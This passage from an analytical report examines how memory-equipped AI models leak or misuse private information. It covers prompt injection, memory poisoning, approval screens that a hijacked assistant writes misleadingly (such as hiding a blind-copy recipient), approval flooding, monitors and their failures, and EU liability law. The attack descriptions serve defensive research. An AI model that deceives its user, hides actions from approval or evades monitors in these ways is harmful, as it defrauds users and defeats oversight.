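| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | As part of a booking |

Changing only the recipient and the terms is enough to make the message to the airline improper. The HAT-Lab assistant that mentioned a user's heart surgery in a flight booking broke the norm in the same way.

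The theory allows some new uses of old information. An airline has to know that a passenger needs a wheelchair, though it rarely needs the diagnosis. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain that when a new practice breaks an established norm, Nissenbaum's method is to weigh its effects on the people involved, the ethical and political values at stake and the purposes of the setting. An assistant that chose an aisle seat because of the user's chest pains would probably pass, since the airline would learn only which seat the user wanted.

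Contextual integrity is harder to apply to deception of the user. If a compromised assistant says that the only hotel near a heart clinic needs a deposit today, it uses the health worry to deceive the person who confided it, and nobody else learns anything. The theory can cover this if we treat moving the worry from the health conversation into the travel task as a separate flow, but most tests count only what reaches an outsider. Few researchers seem likely to object to the theory, since *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as perhaps the dominant one among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, and cites a study that found no dissenters among computer scientists who discuss it.

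### Limits on storage, retrieval and sending

Developers can limit what an assistant stores, what it retrieves for a task, and what it sends to others.

Only a limit on what the assistant stores helps against someone who copies its memory files, as thieves did with one user's OpenClaw assistant. The limit has to take effect before the theft, and removing information after it has been stored is unreliable. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) asked five memory systems to forget particular facts. The best one forgot 47 percent, and three forgot none, partly because the test setup gave those three no way to act on the request. Even the best system only hid the deleted memories from its searches and kept them in a raw log, where a thief could read them.

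Limiting retrieval keeps information out of the model's context but leaves it in storage. This helps against instructions hidden in an email or web page, because a hijacked model can't use information outside its context. It doesn't protect against a dishonest operator or a thief who has the files.

Limiting what an assistant can send can stop a hijacked assistant from passing the user's secrets to a stranger or using them in a message to the user's sister. The limit doesn't apply when the assistant gives the user a false answer, because that answer stays within the conversation.

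### One session or many

Let *M* be everything an assistant has stored about its user, and *A(t)* the part of *M* that the limits allow for task *t*. An attacker who controls one session sees at most *A(t)*. One who stays for *n* tasks sees at most the union of what each task allows:

*A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ … ∪ A(tₙ)*

Suppose Ruth, the garden designer in the invented example, has an assistant that holds 200 memories, and an attacker controls it for a week. These numbers are also invented.

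| Task | Memories allowed | New to the attacker | Total seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a train | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reply to a client | 25 | 21 | 33 |
| Plan her sister's birthday | 18 | 14 | 47 |
| Prepare a tax payment | 20 | 15 | 62 |
| Ask about a sore back | 16 | 11 | 73 |

No single task exposes more than an eighth of the memories, but after five tasks the attacker has seen over a third. Booking another train would expose little more, because it needs mostly the same 12 memories. How much the attacker learns therefore depends more on the variety of Ruth's tasks than on how often she uses her assistant, so limiting context gives the least protection to people who rely on one assistant for everything.

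The number of memories the attacker has seen can grow quickly. If each memory has a 5 percent chance of being allowed in any one task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that the attacker has seen a given memory after *n* tasks is *1 − 0.95ⁿ*. That is 40 percent after 10 tasks and 87 percent after 40.

Private facts can accumulate in this way even when nobody is attacking. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models the memories of 10 invented people, with about 147 facts each, and had them write messages to recipients such as landlords and employers. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1 percent of the facts it should have withheld after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure reached 25.1 percent because the repeat runs leaked additional facts. The measure counts a fact as leaked once it has appeared in any wrong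 message, so the percentage can never fall. This makes it suitable for estimating what an attacker who keeps a copy of every message could collect.

Limiting context works best when something else quickly ends the attacker's access. It offers less protection against a poisoned memory or a stolen account, which can give an attacker weeks of access.

### Rules inside and outside the model

The easiest limit to impose is an instruction for the model to ignore whatever the task doesn't need. All the information stays in the context, so the limit works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

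In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) compared such an instruction with a limit outside the model. One model reads the user's request and data, but nothing from the outsider, and selects the details the task requires. A second model then talks to the outsider with only those details in its context. The outsider may still fool the second model, but that model can reveal only the selected details.

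The researchers tested this with invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. With only an instruction to guide it, Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4 percent of private details when outsiders simply asked for them, but only 45.2 percent when they added a false story to justify the request. With the separate selection step, it withheld 97.2 percent without the false stories and 96.7 percent with them. GPT-4 did somewhat worse. Even with the separate step, the false stories reduced the share it withheld from 97.0 to 86.8 percent. With the instruction alone, it withheld 31.4 percent when given the false stories.

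These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to trick, but a model's discretion can also fail when nobody is trying to trick the model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless additional training can damage that discretion. For example, a model trained further to be helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Updating a model could therefore weaken a privacy rule even if the developer leaves the rule unchanged. Microsoft warns that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and recommends controlling access to memory with separate, predictable software. Goel and colleagues add that several agents may share one user's memory. If each agent decides for itself what to disclose, one careless agent can expose the information.

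A limit enforced outside the assistant also has weaknesses. In AirGapAgent, a language model still selects the data the assistant can use, and it needs a clear description of the task. When the model was given only the general area, such as health or scheduling, the share of private details withheld fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent. Real users often write requests as vague as "sort out Friday". Bagdasarian and colleagues also assumed that the user's request and stored data were genuine, but an attacker can write the request after taking over the account, or influence the selection by poisoning the memory.

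### What the limits cost

Assistants usually search their memory for entries that resemble the request. A request for a flight may therefore bring up a note about chest pains on a plane, even if the booking doesn't need it. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant should retrieve a memory only if it may properly influence the current task, rather than whenever it resembles the request. The paper's filter, MemGate, is a small neural network between the memory and the main model. It compares each candidate memory with the request, plays down the features that make an unsuitable memory look relevant, and reranks the candidates.

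Goel and colleagues had a language model check each retrieved memory and pass on sensitive information only when the task clearly needed it. In a separate test, they set rules against storing a category of information, such as health, and had a model screen each new entry.

| Limit | Leakage without | Leakage with | Usefulness without | Usefulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select details before contact, outsiders using false stories (Bagdasarian and colleagues, Gemini Ultra) | 54.8% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
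| Check retrieved memories (Goel and colleagues) | 57.6% | 31.8% | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Rank memories again (Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini) | 27.0% | 3.5% | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| Ban storage of a category (Goel and colleagues) | up to 100% | up to 15.6% | 100% | 84.5% |

The rows use different measures, so they show what each limit changed but not which limit is best. In the first row, leakage is the share of private details revealed, and usefulness is the share of proper questions answered correctly. The second row uses the share of tasks with at least one leak and the share of answers rated helpful. The third uses the share of answers that an unrelated memory improperly influenced and a score for answering questions about past conversations. The fourth uses the share of banned facts that the system could still recall and the share of permitted facts it recalled.

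The check on retrieved memories reduced helpfulness only slightly, but the assistant still leaked something in almost a third of tasks. The share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9 to 46.0 percent. An assistant with no memory leaked in 2.9 percent of tasks and was helpful in 33.9 percent.

MemGate does not appear to lower the average score, but on the "open-domain" questions in the same test, the score fell from 22.8 to 16.9. The benefit also depends on the model, since unrelated memories influenced at most 2 percent of GPT-5.1's answers even without a filter.

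A more serious problem is that MemGate compares each memory with the request it receives. If a hijacked model can write its own memory searches, it can search for health worries, and the filter will probably let the health memories through. Zhang and colleagues tested MemGate against users who planted misleading memories, but not against a hijacked model that chose its own searches. AirGapAgent handles this better because it uses the user's request to select information before the outsider can influence anything.

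Useful assistants often leak more. In *CI-Work*, a test of workplace agents, models revealed sensitive information improperly at rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent, and the more useful ones often did so more. In CIMemories, GPT-4o leaked 14.8 percent of the facts it should have withheld but shared only 43.9 percent of those it should have included. Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1 percent and shared 57.6 percent. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced both kinds of sharing. (GPT-5 had also labeled which facts were proper to share, so its own results may look better than they should.)

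The trade-off varies by model, however. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested computer-using agents on everyday requests. On average, the agents completed 68.8 percent of the tasks and leaked information in 67.9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 combined high usefulness with low leakage. A well-behaved model may therefore need fewer limits in ordinary use, but these results don't show how it would behave after an attacker took control of it.

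All of these tests measured leaks or the improper use of memories. None measured whether limiting context made a person harder to deceive.

### When a few facts are enough

In the invented example, the attacker used the name of Ruth's accountant, the date of her tax payment and her memory of an old fine. An honest assistant could reasonably use all three to help her prepare the payment. A perfect limit on context would have hidden these details during the train booking but revealed them during the tax task, when the attacker wanted them.

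The phishing experiments also suggest that limiting context would help only modestly. A friend's name was enough to fool most of the students, and longer profiles did not make university staff easier to fool.

Limits would still make an attacker's work harder. An attacker who controlled only the train booking would have to lie about trains, or wait for a better task and risk being discovered. It would also be harder to learn which users have money.

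Limiting context could also make an assistant easier to fool. A colleague's past requests can help an assistant recognize an unauthorized one, so hiding this history to protect the user's privacy would make such requests harder to detect.

### Email needs contacts and style

To answer a client's email, an assistant needs to know who the client is, what the client and the user last agreed, and roughly how the user writes. If *A(t)* for email has to contain the whole mailbox, the limit gives no protection in the task where impersonation is easiest.

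An assistant doesn't need the whole mailbox to draft a single reply to a client. It could see only the current correspondence with that client. LOLCopilot began by listing the victim's main collaborators, which would be impossible in a session limited to one correspondent. But an attacker who kept access over a month of replies would still collect most of the active address book.

Writing style is harder to handle, because the best samples are old messages full of details about other people. A developer could replace them with a short description, such as "brief, rarely uses exclamation marks, signs with an initial". This would expose much less, but the assistant would probably imitate the user less well, whether it was working for the user or an attacker. None of the tests covered here included this approach.

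All of this assumes the limit covers the assistant's tools as well as its memories. Hiding a stored note about Ruth's accountant doesn't help if the model can search her inbox for his name. The tests of memory limits mostly leave this out, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't include complex tool use.

Even a narrow task can mix proper and improper requests. A client might ask for an invoice and a colleague's home address in the same message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when one message contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65 percent of cases. Limiting the session to one client would keep the address out of the assistant's context only if it didn't appear in that client's correspondence.

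### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

A user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session they mention the code they used to book it. Later they come across a public directory that shows the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. None of the three facts is sensitive alone, but together they reveal when and where the user is going to counseling.

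Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, invented 288 cases like this one and gave assistants an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list. With six memory systems, the assistants stated the full secret in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 22.9 percent when the model could read every past conversation.

A rule that judges memories one at a time can't prevent this, because no single memory contains the secret. The five parameters in Nissenbaum's theory don't help much either. One of them is the type of information, which means a meaningful category such as a diagnosis, and a booking code doesn't belong to any such category until somebody looks it up.

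The researchers tried five limits on two of the memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT.

| Limit | A-Mem: secrets stated | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: secrets stated | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Instruct the model to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Mask personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Remove names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
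| Retrieve only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

The same model with no memory completed 12.8 percent of the tasks. Retrieving a single record from A-Mem therefore stopped the disclosures by making the memory almost useless, and with masking the assistant did worse than with no memory. Completion rates were low throughout. A model three times the size did only slightly better, completing 12.5 to 26.7 percent of the tasks with the whole memory in its context, depending on the memory system and on whether it reasoned before answering.

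Filtering the answer appears to work best by a clear margin, but the filter received a description of what each task permitted, which a real product would have to infer. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information.

Removing the links between records is more promising. If the assistant replaces a name with a different label in each record, the facts remain available but the model can't easily connect them to the same person. The completion rate barely changed, but refusals with A-Mem rose from 7.2 to 14.1 percent and the answers became less helpful on tasks that depended on their content.

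These disclosures were accidental, but an attacker would combine the facts deliberately. The attacker could collect them in separate sessions and join them elsewhere, so limiting the assistant to one record at a time would only slow the attack. Filtering answers wouldn't stop a compromised assistant from using the secret to choose what to tell the user. The surest protection against a patient attacker is to leave at least one of the facts unstored, but nobody knows in advance which fact will matter.

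### Settings and the law

Users today can limit an assistant's context mainly through its settings. OpenAI introduced temporary chats, which create no memories, in 2024, and a year later let users keep one project's memory separate from everything else. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude incognito chats and a separate memory for each project, Google added temporary chats to Gemini, and Meta let users delete what its assistant had remembered. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers, announced in 2024, to keep no user data after answering a request. This protects users against a prying operator, but not against an injected instruction already in the context.

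A project with its own memory is in effect an *A(t)* that the user defines by hand. Someone who keeps health in one project and travel in another has a simple barrier between information about their chest pains and their dealings with the airline, provided that connected apps don't bypass it. Keeping different users' information separate also matters. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents serving several users, adding a shared memory store raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9 to 65.5 percent, but it also raised the rate at which information reached someone who shouldn't see it from 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

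In Microsoft's office assistant, an organization can control memory-based personalization for all its staff, and security teams can see in a log when a memory changed. Employees therefore don't have to decide about personalization themselves, but private users have no security team to check their assistant's memory for changes.

Settings may not be enough. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that systems based on notice and consent are fundamentally flawed because they assume people can understand everything relevant when they agree, and that clearer policies won't fix this. An assistant's memory strengthens her argument, because people can hardly judge the risk of a profile that the assistant builds without being asked. She proposes setting rules for each context on what a service may collect and whom it may share it with.

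European law partly requires such limits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data "limited to what is necessary" for their purposes, which is called data minimization. By default, they must also use only the data necessary for each specific purpose. If each task counted as a separate purpose, the regulation would come close to requiring *A(t)*. But a company could argue that its purpose is to provide an assistant that knows the user well, which would make nearly all of the user's data necessary. The regulation also exempts purely personal activity, so it imposes few obligations on someone who runs OpenClaw at home to organize their own life.

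### Which information to limit

A limit on how much information an assistant can use is easy to write and check, but it hurts the user as much as the attacker. Suppose an assistant keeps a random quarter of its memories, and a lie depends on three particular ones. The chance that the assistant keeps all three is about 1 in 64, and an honest task that depends on the same three memories is just as unlikely to work.

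The experiments on persuasion and phishing suggest that the kind of information matters more than the amount, since the clearest gains came from facts relevant to the decision and from a coworker's name and a shared project.

Hiding a user's fears, illnesses and grief from an assistant would reduce its usefulness the least, because few tasks need them. It would give an attacker fewer ways to pressure the user, and it would matter most to people who would be harmed by the exposure itself, such as someone hiding an illness from an employer. It would do less against payment fraud, since the lie told to Ruth would probably have worked without the old fine.

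Limiting context by broad category can also let through information that should be withheld. In CIMemories, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7 percent of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14.3 percent of those it should not have received. A rule that allowed financial information for financial tasks would have permitted both.

The EU regulation already sets stricter rules for some kinds of information, including health, religious belief and sexual orientation. A list designed to prevent fraud would instead include who can ask the user for money, which payments are due and when the user will be hard to reach. An assistant that manages someone's mail and calendar needs all of this information every day.

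## Safeguards that leave the assistant's knowledge intact

Developers can make an assistant harder to hijack, or less useful to a hijacker, without removing anything it knows. In the invented example, Ruth's assistant could still know her accountant's name and the date her tax is due, but the safeguards would have to stop an attacker from using that knowledge to obtain a payment.

### Recording where each memory came from

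Software can limit the harm from memory poisoning by labeling each memory with its source, such as the user's own words or a particular email, and blocking payments triggered by outside claims. The assistant may still store a false memory, but can't act on it without asking the user.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on a simulated office assistant. Across 60 sessions, the assistant read documents, some of which contained planted items such as a false account number for a supplier. Each of six models faced 150 planted items under three conditions. In the first, there were no labels. In the second, the model saw the labels but could ignore them. In the third, software outside the model enforced the labels and asked a simulated user to confirm any action that relied on an outside fact.

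| Model | Attack success, no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Used outside facts in drafts, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 9% |

Showing the labels was enough for four models but not for the other two. Enforcement is safer, also because an update could make a careful model careless. The remaining 5 percent for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The figure was 15 percent when the user approved half of them.

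The last column matters more for deception. It covers requests to prepare something without acting on it, such as adding a supplier to a draft payment sheet, when the assistant had only outside facts to use. The enforced rules didn't apply to drafts, and most of the models used those facts at least some of the time. A user who then pays from the sheet sends the money to the attacker, even though the assistant broke no rule.

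With enforcement, 14 percent of requests needed the user's help even when nobody was attacking. The user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each true fact from outside, and the software then treated that fact as the user's own statement. That is a modest burden, but the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might look up the account number in the attacker's email and read it back to the assistant.

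The labels also have to stay correct when the assistant summarizes its memories. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can turn a web page's suggestion into a note about how the user likes to work. The remedy is for software to store the source separately from the text and check the source whenever the assistant acts.

Screening memories for hostile content is a weaker defense. Microsoft runs classifiers that remove malicious input before its office assistant stores anything, and checks whether each explicit change to memory matches what the user wanted, but it has published no success rates for either. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter refused none of 360 false memories, presumably because a false statement can look like a true one. The paper also tested ranking outside memories lower in searches, but found no usable setting. Any penalty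 large enough to matter made accurate outside facts nearly impossible to retrieve.

Recording the source of each memory makes it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, none of those items remained in the memories labeled with their sources. Without labels, 67 to 93 percent of the planted items that had been saved remained. The experiment didn't measure how many legitimate memories were removed with them.

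Users could also review the list themselves, and an account number labeled "from an email by a stranger" would be much more informative than the number alone. But few users are likely to find a false memory by browsing, since people missed most of HAT-Lab's attacks even when an alert interrupted them.

### Keeping hostile text away from the tools

Developers can limit what a prompt injection can do by splitting the assistant's work between two models. The first, a planner, receives the user's request, chooses the steps and controls the tools, but never reads outside content. The second reads that content and answers the planner's questions, but has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that, with this split, instructions hidden in an email can't add an action to the plan, however persuasive they are.

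This protection comes from the design and doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack. It also leaves the user's own information available to the planner. But it makes some tasks impossible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the planner can't work out the steps if they appear only in untrusted content. For example, the assistant can't carry out a request to do whatever the landlord's email requires.

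An attacker can also change the data without changing the plan. If Ruth asks for the account number in her accountant Colin's latest email, and the email is a forgery, the second model will report the forged number and the planner will use it. CaMeL, a design that builds on this split, labels data by origin and checks those labels before each action. Labeling data is not enough when the plan depends on a message's contents. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice today if it is described as overdue in the supplier's email. The attacker can't add a payment, but can decide whether the planned one happens. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to cover such cases.

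The split can fail when several agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a database agent and a coordinating agent both safely treat a hostile instruction as data. The instruction then reaches an email agent, whose planner reads it directly and sends private information to the attacker.

None of this protects a user who only wants a summary, because the false claim in the email still reaches the user even when the tools stay safe. The Trojan Hippo rule that blocked sending after contact with outside content had the same gap.

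### Who writes the approval screen

Many assistants ask for approval before they send money or messages. This protects the user only if the description of the action on the screen is accurate, and the assistant often writes that description itself.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a user who asks a compromised assistant to email a report to their boss. The assistant adds a hidden copy to the attacker, then asks for approval to send the report to the boss. Every word of the request is true, but the user can't see the second recipient. If ordinary software builds the approval screen from the actual email, both addresses appear. The researchers showed the two versions to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the assistant's description, and all 15 refused the email when they saw both recipients.

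In a larger test with 609 combinations of tasks and attacks, a simulated approver compared the screen with what the user had asked for. Attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time when the assistant wrote the screen and 3 percent when trusted software did. A second simulated approver believed the assistant's explanation whenever it was visible. For that approver, attacks still succeeded 54 percent of the time with the trusted screen, because it included the explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box cut the rate to 5 percent. This result is a good reason to leave the explanation out, even though it is friendlier than a list of recipients and amounts.

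*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar screen for assistants that operate a web browser. The screen appears outside the web page, reads the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, and checks that the action hasn't changed after approval. It reduced attack success from 68–100 percent, depending on the model, to zero. The assistants completed 78 percent of legitimate tasks, and the screen wrongly blocked none, so the failures probably came from the models. The benchmark had only 24 scenarios and, like the larger test, used simulated approvers, so neither study measured how carefully real people read the screen.

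Users asked to approve an assistant's actions may not read the requests carefully for long. When a compromised assistant flooded a simulated approver with requests, it succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time, even with limits on how many requests could be pending. Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten existing agent systems. None of the seven in which they could measure flooding limited it within a run, and in four of eight, the action could change after the user had approved it.

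Using a separate phone for approvals had no measurable benefit in these experiments because the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's display. It would matter against an attacker who did. European payment rules already require something close to a trusted screen for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

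In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of the newer payment systems for agents, a purchase begins with a signed statement of what the user wants. An agent may sign this statement on the user's behalf, according to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026). The later signatures record the chosen goods and payment method, but they can't establish that the user wanted them.

Even a perfect approval screen would have failed in Ruth's case. Her own banking app showed the actual number of the account receiving the money, but she believed the account was Colin's. A warning that she had never paid this account before might have made her stop, but her assistant had already told her that the details were new.

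### Models that watch for deception

A separate model could read the conversation and warn the user. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (August 2026) tested five models on 300 scripted conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. Something was wrong in 240 of them. For example, the contact might have no authority over the property or send the renter to an unauthorized payment page. The models saw each conversation a little at a time and could let it continue, advise checking, warn the renter or stop it.

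| Model | Stepped in before the harmful request | Stepped in at any point | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 1.7% |

None of the models endorsed a harmful request, so a test for bad advice alone would have passed all five, including the one that never stepped in. The best result is impressive, especially given that developers have since released stronger models. All nine of Claude's misses involved people who had no control over the property they were offering. It stepped in every time the scammer diverted the payment, which is the kind of case most like Ruth's.

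Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam (an invented figure), Claude would catch about 96 of the 100 scams in 100,000 conversations and raise about 1,700 false alarms, or more than 17 for every scam caught. This estimate is very rough, because the 1.7 percent false-alarm rate comes from a single false alarm in 60 honest conversations. But users who got that many false alarms would soon start to ignore them.

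Monitoring a hijacked assistant would be harder than monitoring the scammers in this test, who were outsiders with fixed scripts and couldn't adapt to the warnings. People expect their own assistant to discuss their money, and Google DeepMind's policy studies suggest that it can mislead them without obvious manipulation. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) also notes that popular safety filters flagged none of the AI's conversations in the week-long romance-scam experiment described earlier.

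A monitor might work better if it checked facts rather than looked for pressure. With its own access to Ruth's inbox, it could look for the message Colin supposedly sent about new account details and check where it came from. But a second system would then have to read all her mail, which would give attackers another target. None of these experiments tested this approach.

### When a familiar message may be false

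The user's friends and colleagues may get a false message that comes from the user's address and matches the user's style. Ashraf argues that they should pause and confirm the request through another channel instead of trying to judge whether the message looks genuine. Ashraf cites research showing that people identify deepfakes correctly only about 55.5 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well people recognize a friend's writing, but the advice is at least as sensible for email, which has no voice or face to judge.

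The attacker must not control the other channel. Replying to the email is useless if the compromised assistant answers the reply. Kodathala and colleagues describe two AI agents that made the same mistake. They correctly distrusted a suspicious email, then asked the owner's possibly compromised chat account to confirm that it was genuine.

Calling a number the contact already had is much safer than calling one given in the message. Ashraf predicts that criminals will respond by intercepting such calls and answering in cloned voices. The paper has no data of its own on this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with large payments. Asking about a shared memory is a poor test, because an attacker with years of someone's mail may know the answer. This is one case where private knowledge clearly helps the attacker. A family or small company could instead agree on a phrase in person and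 never write it down.

People can reserve confirmation for requests involving money, passwords or new payment details, since confirming every message would be tiresome. Ruth would have needed to make one phone call, although the attacker chose a day when that call was difficult.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

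The lie told to Ruth fits the first ban well, but it is much harder to say who broke the ban. The Act's rules on use mainly concern deployers, the people or organizations using a system "under its authority" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. A criminal who hides instructions in an email hardly takes that responsibility. The same guidelines say that "use" includes any misuse and that crime never counts as exempt personal activity, so a regulator could still try to apply the ban to the attacker. That would achieve little, since fraud is already a crime and the main difficulty is finding the criminal.

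Ruth may count as the deployer, because she uses the assistant for work and the exemption covers only personal use. But accusing her of manipulating herself would make no sense.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it could cover the company that provides the assistant. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. A company that has published articles about prompt injection against its own products would struggle to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable. A provider that had taken reasonable precautions would still have a good defense, because its assistant was not made to deceive anyone. Releasing the software as open source, as OpenClaw's developers did, does not exempt a provider from the bans.

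The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It specifies when a provider breaks these bans by failing to guard against foreseeable misuse. The bans began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment has no equivalent text for manipulation, so the provider's duty to protect users from a hijacked assistant still rests mostly on the Commission's interpretation.

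### Who bears the loss

A penalty for the provider would not return Ruth's money. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorize. Ruth was deceived into authorizing hers, so in most EU countries she would probably bear the loss unless her bank had made a mistake. By contrast, since October 2024 UK banks have had to reimburse most individuals and very small businesses tricked into making domestic bank transfers, with a limit of £85,000 per claim when the scheme began.

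These rules are less clear when a hijacked assistant makes the payment itself. The user gave it permission to pay for things, but not to pay a thief, and legislators wrote the rules before such assistants existed. A trusted approval screen could weaken the user's claim. Kodathala and colleagues' design produces a signed record that anyone can check, which would help a bank argue that the customer approved the payment. The signature proves that the user's device approved the transaction, but it can't show whether someone lied to the user beforehand.

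Product liability law is unlikely to fill the gap. The EU's new directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. Ruth would have to sue the provider under national contract or negligence law and show that a missing safeguard had caused her loss. Developers therefore have a weaker financial incentive than UK banks to prevent this kind of fraud.

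### If the attacker controls the model

Most of these safeguards assume that an attacker has tricked an honest model. A model compromised from the start, perhaps through tampering with its training, would defeat several of them. Splitting the assistant in two would fail if the compromised model were the planner, which controls the tools. Source labels would remain accurate as long as software assigned them, but the model could still cause harm using only true memories. A monitor would help only if it ran on a different model, and a list of memories would help only if software displayed the stored entries directly rather than having the model describe them.

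A trusted approval screen would protect best against unauthorized actions. Kodathala and colleagues assumed an assistant that chooses every action and word in the attacker's interest. They used a program for checking security protocols to prove that such an assistant can't carry out an action requiring approval unless the user has approved that action or a limited set of similar ones. The proof assumes that users decide from the facts on the screen rather than the assistant's explanation, that the attacker can't register a device as the user's, and that the page displays the request accurately.

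The last assumption would fail if the attacker also controlled the company that runs the assistant and its approval screen. The user would then need checks that somebody else runs. Ruth's bank would still show her the real account number, and Colin could still tell her that it wasn't his.
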